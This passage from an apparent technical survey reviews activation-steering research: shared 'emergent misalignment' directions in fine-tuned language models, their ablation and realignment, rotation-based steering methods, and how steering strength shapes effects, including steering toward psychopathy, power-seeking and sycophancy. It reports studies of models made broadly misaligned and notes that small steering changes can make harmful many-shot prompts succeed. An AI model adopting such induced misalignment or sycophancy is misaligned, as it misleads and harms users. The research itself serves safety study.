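| Nine rank-one adapters, medical advice | Layer 24's direction, at every layer | 11.25 | 1 |
| 336 rank-32 adapters, extreme sports | The same layer-24 direction | 20.2 | 4.5 |

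The most important result is in the last row, where a direction from a small medical fine-tune removed more than three quarters of the misalignment in a much larger fine-tune on a different subject. In a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo reported that directions from different misaligned models had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other. These results led to the claim that emergent misalignment converges on a common direction.

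The direction also has variants for particular subjects. When Soligo and colleagues computed the difference in means only from answers about gender, the resulting vector made every misaligned answer sexist. Their vectors for gender, medicine and finance had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction. At the low end of that range, a unit vector has a component of 0.65 along the general direction and 0.76 perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular component is large enough that it could represent the subject. Soligo and colleagues therefore doubt that they found a separate "sexism" direction, and suggest that these vectors may combine general misalignment with a concept such as gender.

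### The adapter that points elsewhere

Soligo and colleagues trained a single adapter that causes misalignment and found that its output direction u was almost perpendicular to the difference in means at the same layer. The cosine between them was 0.04, slightly above the magnitude of about 0.014 typical of two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. If misalignment has a common direction, the adapter's output should point along it.

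Their first explanation is that both vectors contain the direction that matters, along with a lot of noise. To test this, they removed the component of u along the difference in means. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.04, so this shortens u by less than 0.1%, but misalignment fell by 30%. Most of the misalignment still came from the rest of u.

Ablating the same direction from the whole stream at layer 24, where the adapter sits, lowered misalignment by 76%, and ablating it at every layer lowered it by 98%. The difference between 30% and 76% shows the risk of inferring what training added from what ablation removes. The layers before the adapter process a given text exactly as they do in the original model, and the ablation at layer 24 removes whatever the original weights wrote along the direction as well as the adapter's contribution. The effect can therefore be large even if the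 adapter wrote very little along the direction.

The second explanation is that the two vectors differ but have similar effects in later layers. Soligo and colleagues steered with each vector separately and measured how the activations there changed. The cosine between the two changes reached 0.42, much higher than for random vectors. They attribute this to the network's nonlinear parts, but even a linear layer can bring perpendicular vectors closer in direction. Suppose a layer adds the sum of both coordinates to the first coordinate. The vector (1, 0) then becomes (2, 0), and (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71.

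A value of 0.42 still leaves most of each change unexplained by the other, and Soligo and colleagues call the result initial evidence. It also limits what comparing directions can prove, because two fine-tunes may write in almost perpendicular directions at one layer and still depend partly on the same later computation.

### Why the model does not learn only bad medical advice

A second paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), has the same title as the talk. It examines why a model trained on the medical data becomes broadly misaligned, which the paper calls the general solution. The model could also fit the data with the narrow solution, which is to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise.

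Fine-tuning produced the narrow solution when it included a penalty on KL divergence, but not when good advice on other subjects was mixed into the training data. KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions move from the original model's, and the penalty applied to questions in other domains. In early experiments, ordinary fine-tuning led to bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. With the penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and misaligned answers to 0% of general ones.

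Even a single trained steering vector could learn the narrow solution. This is surprising because the vector adds the same shift at every token, whatever the subject. So later layers must respond to the shift differently when the subject is medicine.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions on efficiency, stability and significance. To measure efficiency, they rescaled the trained parameters to different sizes and measured the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller parameters. To test stability, they added noise to the parameters, and the general solution's loss rose less. Significance is how much a solution of a given size changes the model's predictions on text like its pre-training data, and the general solution changed them more.

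The narrow solution also did not last. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned.

It is odd that being bad at everything should fit medical data better than being bad at medicine. One conjecture is that the narrow solution sometimes fails to recognise when it should apply, and the usual loss punishes such failures severely. Suppose the general solution always gives the harmful next word a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow one gives it 60% when it recognises the context, but 1% in the tenth of cases when it doesn't. Its average loss is

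0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.92

which is worse, although it does better nine times out of ten. The weakness of this account is that language models seldom have trouble recognising a medical question.

The three measures describe the preference for the general solution but don't explain where it comes from. Soligo acknowledged in the talk that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that nobody has checked whether they predict how a new fine-tune will generalise, and that no experiments on pre-training backed the suggestion that it makes general misalignment easy to learn.

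### A direction that makes another model worse

In the medical, financial and sports datasets, people ask for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the directions are still similar when the training data take a different form. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, for example a function that returns a wrong rule about blood donation. They also rewrote a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, as code, and the insecure code as advice. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average, although the content was the same.

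They then extracted misalignment directions from fine-tunes of two 32-billion-parameter models and compared them:

| Base model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
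| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The agreement that Soligo and colleagues had found reappeared when the data resembled ordinary conversation, even for the harmless subject of taste. It was weaker or absent between conversation and code. Soligo's talk had listed an insecure-code fine-tune among those that share the direction, so the two groups' results conflict on code. This may be partly because they used different base models.

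The ablation result is harder to reconcile with a common mechanism than the low cosines are, since the single adapter showed that low cosines alone would not refute one. Li and colleagues started with an Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at layer 32 lowered this to 1.30%, but instead removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

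The geometry at that layer does not easily explain the rise. Let e be the medical model's misalignment direction and d the insecure-code one. Ablating d changes an activation's component along e by −(d·h)(d·e), where h is the activation. If d·e is −0.04 and the activation has a component of 10 along d, its component along e rises by only 0.4. More likely, d also includes unintended differences between the two sets of answers, such as how often they contain code, and some of these support normal behaviour in the medical model. The reversal comes from one pair of datasets in one model, but it is enough to show that a direction taken from one misaligned model is not always safe to remove from another.

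Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads more to prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the base model's activation for each of 822 prompts lay from the average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts further from that average drew less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern was almost absent before fine-tuning. The correlation somewhat overstates the relationship, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model.

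They also argue that fine-tuning differs from adopting an evil persona, since models given a system prompt to be evil showed an average correlation of only −0.08. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and the prompted Olmo model followed the pattern as closely as the fine-tuned one, so the argument is weaker than the average suggests.

### Realignment and the length of answers

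Other researchers had reported that a little training on good data reverses emergent misalignment, which would suggest that the change is shallow. Rao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. The result seemed dramatic at first, because about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky data.

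The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. This happened both with one rank-one adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Their results confirm that narrow data can cause broad misalignment but undermine conclusions about how permanent it is.

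### Shared parts and what is left of the common direction

Similar directions could arise from different computations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for attention heads shared by three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the layer 23 activation towards the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes, an overlap that would almost never occur by chance.

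Next, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model while it generated answers:

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers (%) | Top five heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one fine-tune to another recovered 59% to 119% of their usual effect on the model's preference for fixed harmful answers. This is good evidence that the heads help to produce misalignment, but the test used only nine prompts. All three directions came from the same pairs of answers, written by the medical model, which may have increased the overlap. A head may also only pass on changes made earlier in the network. All three datasets consist of advice,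 so the study has no bearing on the conflict with insecure code.

Nadaf's experiments suggest that the shared structure exists before fine-tuning. He had the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. The differences gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code, and the subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. Adding the shared structure to the original model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. However, the model didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so the removal may have blocked most of what the model could learn from the data. Three kinds of weight edit made after training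 did not remove the misalignment.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. Fine-tunes of the same base model on harmful advice or conversation learn similar directions, and removing such a direction suppresses much of the misalignment in related fine-tunes. But not every adapter writes this direction, as the cosine of 0.04 shows, and not all misaligned models share it. Nadaf's results also suggest that the structure behind it has more than one dimension. In both Qwen and Olmo, removing a direction estimated from the misaligned model itself reduced the misalignment, so a repair by ablation should use a direction estimated from the model being repaired.

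## Rotating a direction instead of removing or adding it

Removing or adding a direction changes an activation's length, but rotating it does not. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, argue that length matters because activations in the same layer are roughly equal in length. Adding a large vector makes them abnormally long and can reduce the output to gibberish, while a vector small enough to avoid this may have too little effect.

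How much activation lengths vary depends on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured them at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers of seven models. The standard deviation was 6–9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma 2 9B. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found that lengths also grow roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so adding a vector that turns an early activation a long way may hardly turn a late one.

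Normalisation complicates the argument for preserving length, because doubling the residual stream's length does not change the next layer's normalised input. But the layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream, so doubling the stream's length halves the relative size of that output.

### What a rank-one change allows

A map of the form I + u kᵀ turns x into x + (k·x)u, whose squared length is

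|x|² + 2(k·x)(u·x) + (k·x)²|u|²

For the map to preserve every length, the last two terms must add up to zero for every x. Where k·x is not zero, dividing by it gives

2u·x + |u|²(k·x) = 0

The left side is the dot product of x with the fixed vector 2u + |u|²k. Only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with every such x, so k = −2u/|u|². Writing d for u/|u|, the map becomes

I − 2d dᵀ

This reflection is therefore the only length-preserving map of the form I + u kᵀ, apart from the identity. It is the scaling edit at a = 2, which reverses the component along d. Its strength cannot be adjusted, because any value of a other than 0 or 2 changes the length of every activation with a component along d.

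A rotation in a plane takes two reflections. Reflecting along d₁ and then along d₂ turns the plane containing them by twice the angle between them. For example, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (1, 1)/√2 are 45° apart. The reflection along d₁ sends (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and the reflection along d₂ sends that to (0, 1), a turn of 90°. Multiplying the two matrices gives

(I − 2d₂d₂ᵀ)(I − 2d₁d₁ᵀ) = I − 2d₁d₁ᵀ − 2d₂d₂ᵀ + 4(d₁·d₂)d₂d₁ᵀ

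The terms after the identity matrix I produce output only along d₁ and d₂, so the change has rank at most two. If it had rank one, the rotation would have to be a reflection, which leaves at least one direction in the plane unchanged. This is impossible because a rotation by less than a full turn moves every direction in the plane.

### Sending one direction to another

Suppose d represents French and d' represents German, both with length 1, and one wants the network to treat French as German. The map

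I + (d' − d)dᵀ

removes the component along d and adds the same amount along d'. It leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. Applied to a layer's output matrix W, it gives W + (d' − d)(Wᵀd)ᵀ, a rank-one edit that makes the layer write along d' whatever it would have written along d.

This map distorts other vectors. The determinant of I + u kᵀ, which is the factor by which it multiplies volumes, is 1 + k·u. Here that is

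1 + d·(d' − d) = d·d'

With d = (1, 0) and d' = (0.6, 0.8), the determinant is 0.6. The map sends (1, 1) to (0.6, 1.8) and (1, −1) to (0.6, −0.2), changing their lengths from 1.41 to 1.90 and 0.63, respectively.

If d' is at right angles to d, the determinant is zero and the map loses information. With d' = (0, 1), both (1, 2) and (2, 1) become (0, 3), so later layers can no longer distinguish a little French with a lot of German from a lot of French with a little German.

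Another rank-one map, the reflection along d − d', also sends d to d' and preserves the length of every vector, but it sends d' to d. The table compares these maps with a rotation when d and d' are perpendicular.

| Map | Rank of the change | d becomes | d' becomes | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection, I + (d' − d)dᵀ | 1 | d' | d' | 0 |
| Reflection along d − d' | 1 | d' | d | −1 |
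| Rotation by 90° | 2 | d' | −d | 1 |

Redirection turns French into German and leaves German alone. This loses information but may still be what one wants. Reflection swaps the two languages. Rotation preserves all the information but turns German into the opposite of French, which may not correspond to anything in the network.

### Householder pseudo-rotation

Pham and Nguyen's method turns each activation by its own angle. In each edited layer, a linear probe w without a constant term separates activations for desired answers from those for undesired ones. If the probe classifies an activation x as undesired, the method reflects it:

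x̄ = x − 2(w·x)w/|w|²

A small neural network then predicts how far to turn x, as an angle γ between 0° and 180°. With ω for the angle between x and x̄, the result is

x' = (sin γ / sin ω) x̄ + (sin(ω − γ) / sin ω) x

This vector has the same length as x and lies at an angle γ from it, in the plane of x and x̄. For example, let w = (1, 0) and x = (−3, 4). The reflection is (3, 4), and a predicted angle of 90° gives x' = (4, 3). Since x̄ differs from x by a multiple of w, the method turns x towards w, and using the reflection to calculate the turn takes little compute. No weight edit can reproduce the method, because whether x is turned and by what angle both depend nonlinearly on x.

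Pham and Nguyen edited the five layers where probes were most accurate and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.8% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 36.4% to 52.3% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In Mistral-7B-Instruct it rose from 54.3% to 55.0%, well within the standard error of 2.5 points. Li and colleagues' method, which adds fixed vectors at attention heads, reached 33.7% and 39.9% in the two Llama models.

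These large gains don't show that preserving length helped, because the rotation used a trained network to choose an angle for each activation, while the added vectors were fixed. A fairer comparison is with a network that predicts a separate vector to add to each activation, which scored 33.7% on Llama 2 and 29.3% on Llama 3. However, predicting thousands of coordinates is harder than predicting one angle, so training difficulty may explain the difference. Without the angle predictor, rotation's accuracy was within a point of the unedited models', so the gain depended on the learned angles.

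The method also raised Llama 2's accuracy on a set of simple ethical questions from 21.7% to 60.9%. All the reported scores on this set are multiples of 1/23, which suggests that the test had only 23 questions.

### Angular Steering

Vu and Nguyen use one fixed plane for all activations. They compute a difference in means at two points in every block and choose the difference most similar to the others as the feature direction, b₁. For the second axis, b₂, they take the direction along which these differences vary most, remove its component along b₁, and scale the result to length 1.

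Rotation by a fixed angle φ multiplies the activation by

R = I + (cos φ − 1)(b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ) + sin φ (b₂b₁ᵀ − b₁b₂ᵀ)

The rotation R is linear, so it can be stored in the weights by replacing a layer's output matrix W with RW. Vu and Nguyen instead act on the normalised input of each attention layer and MLP. Storing the same rotation there would mean replacing each matrix W that multiplies the input with WR.

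As with partial removal, rotating each layer's output once differs from rotating the whole stream after every layer. The second method rotates earlier layers' contributions again each time, so with turns of 10°, the first contribution would be back where it started after 36 rotations.

In practice, Vu and Nguyen rotate activations to a target angle θ:

h' = h − p + |p|(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

where p is the part of h that lies in the plane. This keeps the length of h but is not linear. At θ = 0, it sends both (3, 4) and (−3, −4) in the plane to (5, 0), whereas a linear map would send opposite vectors to opposite results. It also discards the activation's original position in the plane, which a fixed turn preserves. An adaptive version applies the formula only to activations with a positive component along b₁.

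If p is zero, neither kind of rotation changes the activation, so neither can introduce a feature. Otherwise, rotation can't make the component along b₁ larger than |p|, whereas addition can make it any size. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a random vector has only about 2% of its length in a given plane.

Vu and Nguyen tested the method on emotions as well as refusal. They steered models to angles 10° apart and had another model rate the happiness of the answers. The score started low at 0°, rose until 140°, and fell between 290° and 310°. When asked how it was feeling, a model steered to 0° answered "nothing left to feel anymore. just numb." At 230°, it said it was "absolutely fabulous and full of joy".

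The choice of plane affected how coherent the text was. In experiments on refusal, Vu and Nguyen compared their fixed plane with the plane through each activation h and the feature direction. They measured perplexity, which is higher when the unsteered model predicts the text less well. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity peaked at 2.7 with the fixed plane and at 33.5 with the plane through h. The fixed plane had the lower peak in all six models.

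### Ablation is not a 90-degree rotation

Vu and Nguyen describe ablation as a special case of their method, in which the activation h is rotated to 90° from the feature direction d. Their derivation is correct for the plane through h and d. Ablation leaves only the part of h perpendicular to d, and rescaling that part to the original length of h gives the same vector as rotating h to 90° from d within that plane.

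But Angular Steering normally uses the fixed plane of b₁ and b₂, where the derivation doesn't hold. Let an activation be

h = 3b₁ + 4b₂ + q

where q is perpendicular to the plane. Ablating b₁ gives 4b₂ + q, while steering to 90° gives 5b₂ + q. Both results have no component along the feature direction, but the rotation has moved the length of that component to the second axis. Rescaling cannot make the results equal because q is the same in both. If h had −4b₂ instead, ablation would leave −4b₂, while steering to 90° would again give 5b₂.

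The difference matters if b₂ has its own meaning, which it probably does, since it comes from directions estimated for the same feature. In the happiness test, for example, the sample answer at 100° was peaceful and contented rather than emotionless.

### Rotating only some layers

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, propose rotating by a fixed angle and only in certain layers. If μ₊ and μ₋ are a layer's mean activations with and without the feature, the method edits the layer only when

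(μ₊·d)(μ₋·d) < 0

so that the two means lie on opposite sides of zero along d. This condition makes sense for a rotation, which turns activations around zero. If the means have components of 2 and −2, a half-turn swaps them. If they have components of 8 and 4, the classes are just as far apart, but a half-turn sends them to −8 and −4, where neither class was before.

Dang and Ngo compared their method with Angular Steering in eight models. The next table shows four of them. The repetition figures are the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one, averaged over all angles. The arithmetic scores come from 100 problems, with each method set to the angle that steered most effectively in a separate test.

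| Model | Repetition: angular / adaptive / selective (%) | Arithmetic: unsteered (%) | Arithmetic: angular / adaptive / selective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 82 / 42 / 2 | 70 | 0 / 8 / 69 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46 / 41 / 5 | 78 | 0 / 72 / 72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 / 18 / 2 | 88 | 0 / 85 / 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 / 6 / 11 | 85 | 64 / 88 / 88 |

Selective Steering did far less damage in the small models, but had no clear advantage over adaptive steering in Llama-3.1-8B. The methods differ in both the choice of layers and the kind of rotation, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

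Angular Steering's target-angle formula preserves the activation's length, because it keeps the length of the part inside the plane and leaves the rest unchanged. Dang and Ngo claim that it doesn't, and attribute part of the improvement to preserving length. They prove that steering to 0° usually changes the activation and conclude that its length must change too, but different vectors can have the same length, as (3, 4) and (5, 0) do.

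They also compared the two formulas in the same layers, and only the fixed turn worked. But they set both to 200°, which is the amount of turning in the fixed-turn formula and the final position in the target-angle formula. The target-angle formula might have worked at another setting.

### Separating angle from length

In June 2026, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods that all steer in the plane through the activation x and the feature direction d. Let r be the length of x and c the cosine of its angle with d. Then

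x = r(c d + √(1 − c²) v)

where v is a unit vector perpendicular to d. The methods differ in whether they preserve r, and in whether they give every token the same final cosine, γ.

| Method | Result | Keeps length | Same cosine for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | x + m d | No | No |
| Addition with length restored | x + m d, rescaled to length r | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | x + m d, with m chosen for each token | No | Yes |
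| Spherical steering | r(γ d + √(1 − γ²) v) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed turn towards d | x turned by a fixed angle, stopping at d | Yes | No |
| Spherical steering with scaled length | β times the result of spherical steering | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

Matched addition uses the strength

m = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

For d = (1, 0), x = (3, 4) and γ = 0.8, this gives m = 2.33 and the result (5.33, 4). Spherical steering gives (4, 3), which points the same way but is shorter. It keeps the length of x at 5, so when the component along d grows from 3 to 4, the component perpendicular to d shrinks from 4 to 3.

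Aparin and Gaintseva ran tests on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first checked whether an activation's length carries information about these concepts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for truthfulness were 81.6% accurate on the original activations, 81.1% on activations rescaled to length 1, and 53.8% on the lengths alone. The other models and concepts showed the same pattern, which supports the idea that an activation's direction represents the concept.

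However, strictly preserving length did more damage at large angles. The table gives averages over the models and datasets. The perplexity ratio compares each steered model with the unsteered one on Wikipedia text, and the gain is the percentage-point improvement in the target behaviour.

| Target cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, length kept | Perplexity ratio, length × 1.2 | Gain, length kept | Gain, length × 1.2 |
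|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The length of the activations matters most at strengths one would want to avoid. At γ = 0.7, making the activations 20% longer nearly halved the perplexity but still left it at 83.5 times normal, so the model was badly damaged. At γ = 0.3, most of the behavioural gain was already present, and the extra length made almost no difference.

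Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information besides the steered concept, but normalisation removes the factor β before the next layer receives the stream. Another explanation is that when the stream is 20% longer, later layers' outputs have 83% as much influence on it, so their responses to an unusual input disturb it less.

Restoring the activation's original length after adding a vector made little difference. Rotating every token's activation by a fixed angle was much more damaging at high strengths than addition with length restored, even though both preserve length. One possible reason is that the first token's activation is extremely long in Llama and Qwen models, so adding a fixed vector barely turns it, while a fixed-angle rotation turns it as far as any other token's. This would favour addition over rotation in models that depend on the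 first token's activation changing little.

### A test on sycophancy

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (August 2026), Chen, Feng and colleagues tested Angular Steering on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets, and recorded the largest change each method produced in each direction.

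On average, Angular Steering raised the share of honest answers by at most 2.2 percentage points and lowered sycophancy by at most 2.0. Adding a difference-in-means vector improved these measures by 8.2 and 13.2 points, and showing the model examples of resisting pressure improved them by 11.7 and 13.4. Rotation could worsen both measures by more than it improved them, lowering honesty by up to 11.8 points and raising sycophancy by up to 13.2. The plane of rotation therefore had some connection with the behaviour, but no angle reliably raised the share of honest answers.

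The result also varied erratically with the angle. In Llama, most angles had little effect, and in Gemma, opposite angles led to similar behaviour. The rank correlation between the setting and its intended effect averaged −0.29, though this measure suits a scale with two ends better than a circle, where 350° is next to 0°.

Chen and colleagues' own method did best, raising honesty by up to 13.5 points with a rank correlation of 0.92. It does not preserve the activation's length. It subtracts a fixed vector, then multiplies the part of the activation in a subspace of 100 or 150 dimensions by β² and the rest by β. Normalisation removes most of the common factor β, so the main effect is to amplify the part in the subspace relative to the rest. This is closer to the scaling edit than to a rotation, but it uses at least 100 directions instead of one.

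## How the strength of an intervention determines its effect

Every method described so far has a setting for how far to move an activation. Researchers have mostly chosen it by trial, running the model at several strengths and keeping the one that produces the behaviour without garbling the text. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, still does this. For contrastive activation addition, it searched multipliers from −2 to 2 and chose 1. For vectors from principal component analysis and linear probes, it searched −2 to 24 and chose 20 for most models, but 2 for Gemma-7B. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the choice "remains largely heuristic". Since late 2025, several papers have measured how the effect changes across the whole range of strengths and tried to explain the shape of the curve.

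### Small additions shift the log-odds

If a behaviour has probability P, its log-odds are log(P/(1 − P)), which is 0 at 50%. Suppose the log-odds are a linear function of the activation, w·h + b. Adding m v changes them to

w·h + b + m(w·v)

so every unit of m adds the same amount, w·v, whatever the input.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say certain statements, half of which a person with a given trait would endorse. Three of the traits were psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and two were forms of nihilism. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No", so they could read the probability of the trait-matching answer directly. They added a difference-in-means vector at one layer and also varied the number N of example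 answers in the prompt, up to 128. The formula they fitted was

log-odds = b + s m + g N^c

where c is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. On strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98.

A steady change in log-odds can look like a sudden change in behaviour. With b = −4, s = 2 and no examples, raising the steering strength m from 0 to 4 in steps of 1 gives probabilities of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Steering also reduces the number of examples needed to reach the crossover point, where the probability is 50%. With g = 1 and c = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples at m = 0 but only 4 at m = 1. Bigelow and colleagues predicted such crossover points with a correlation of 0.97. This matters for safety because a prompt full of harmful examples that fails on the original model may succeed after a small change in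 steering strength.

On one interpretation, steering changes the model's prior belief and examples serve as evidence. The formula does not depend on this interpretation, since any linear readout of the activation gives the same constant shift.

The law holds only over a limited range. Bigelow and colleagues analysed strengths from −3 to 3 for the first three traits and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the nihilist ones, because the behaviour changed steadily within these ranges. At larger strengths the relationship broke down. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.

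### Separating preference from utility

A strongly steered model may stop producing the target behaviour because it no longer wants to, so to speak, or because it no longer produces sentences. In *Why Steering Works*, published in February 2026, Xu, Wu and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Each test question has two prepared answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that the model gives to these answers. Then

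preference = log(P₊/P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋))

For example, if P₊ = 0.3 and P₋ = 0.1, preference is 1.10 and utility is −0.41. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.15 and 0.01, preference rises to 2.71 and utility falls to −1.66. Steering increases the preference for the concept but makes both answers less likely.

This measure of utility counts only two answers as valid, although most questions have many. Measured utility therefore falls if steering makes the model express the concept in different but equally good words.

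Xu and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B-IT, steered at layer 20, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, steered at layer 14. They compared three forms of intervention:

- an unrestricted update to one MLP down-projection
- a LoRA adapter on the same matrix
- a vector added to the residual stream

They trained each form with the standard text-prediction objective and with RePS, which uses pairs of answers, and then multiplied the result by m. They also tested an untrained difference in means. The tasks were psychopathy questions like those of Bigelow and colleagues, open questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench.

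All three forms gave similar curves. Preference rose in proportion to m at first, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and declined on both sides before levelling off. In some cases, a small push in either direction raised utility slightly.

### A formula for the curves

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues assume that a network's normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that later layers process activations less reliably the further they are from it. A factor D measures how reliable the processing still is:

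D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

D is 1 at m₀, where the line of steered activations meets the manifold, and falls towards zero on both sides. L sets how far one can steer before it falls much, and p sets how fast it falls after that. The two curves are then

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β'D(m) + b'

α is the gain in preference per unit of m, and β and b together set the starting point. Utility has no separate term in m because the steering direction is supposed to affect the concept and not the model's competence.

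The table shows an example with α = 0.5, β = −1, b = 0, m₀ = 0, L = 100 and p = 1. For utility, β' = 6 and b' = −2.

| m | D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.50 | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 12.2 | 0.40 | 2.05 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.9 | −1.8 |

Preference peaks near m = 12, but steering that far would make little sense, because increasing m from 10 to 12.2 raises preference by 0.05 and lowers utility by 0.6.

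At large m, far from m₀, preference changes roughly as m to the power 1 − 2p. It therefore falls back towards b if p is above ½, levels off if p is exactly ½, and keeps growing if p is below ½.

The formula fitted well. Xu and colleagues report R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, for 42 combinations of model, task and method. R² was above 0.95 for all 42 utility curves and 34 of the preference curves, and its lowest value was 0.83.

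### Trained and untrained vectors

The next table gives each vector's test scores. The psychopathy score is the percentage of answers that match the trait, the power-seeking score is a judge model's rating from 0 to 4, and the AxBench score again runs from 0 to 2. SPLIT is a training objective that Xu and colleagues based on their analysis. It trains on both prepared answers to keep utility high, and adds a penalty whenever the preference between them is below a chosen margin.

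| Vector | Gemma: psychopathy (%) | Power-seeking | AxBench | Qwen: psychopathy (%) | Power-seeking | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1.87 | 0.50 | 50 | 2.24 | 0.47 |
| Difference in means | 53 | 2.95 | 1.06 | 55 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| Trained, standard | 97 | 3.30 | 1.45 | 97 | 3.58 | 1.58 |
| Trained, RePS | 98 | 3.61 | 1.56 | 88 | 3.63 | 1.64 |
| Trained, SPLIT | 99 | 3.62 | 1.65 | 98 | 3.65 | 1.65 |

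Training made a large difference, and the choice of objective made a smaller one. The form of the intervention mattered little. With SPLIT, the AxBench scores on Gemma were 1.62 for the weight update, 1.64 for LoRA and 1.65 for the vector, which has by far the fewest parameters. On Qwen, they were 1.43, 1.64 and 1.65 respectively. The AxBench test had only 80 questions, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

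A high R² is weak evidence that an intervention succeeded, because a curve can have the predicted shape and still be too flat to matter. The untrained vector's preference curves for psychopathy had R² values of 0.97 and 0.98, yet the vector hardly changed the answers.

### What the fits do not prove

With separate values of m₀, L and p for each side of zero, the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, so it could closely fit many smooth curves with one bend on each side. A harder test is to fit the formula on training questions and use it to predict the results on test questions. In this test, R² for preference was between 0.65 and 0.80 for vectors on AxBench. For the unrestricted weight updates it was between −1.16 and −12.03, which is worse than predicting the average every time. The shift that a weight update or adapter produces at a given m depends on the input, so it can differ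 on new questions.

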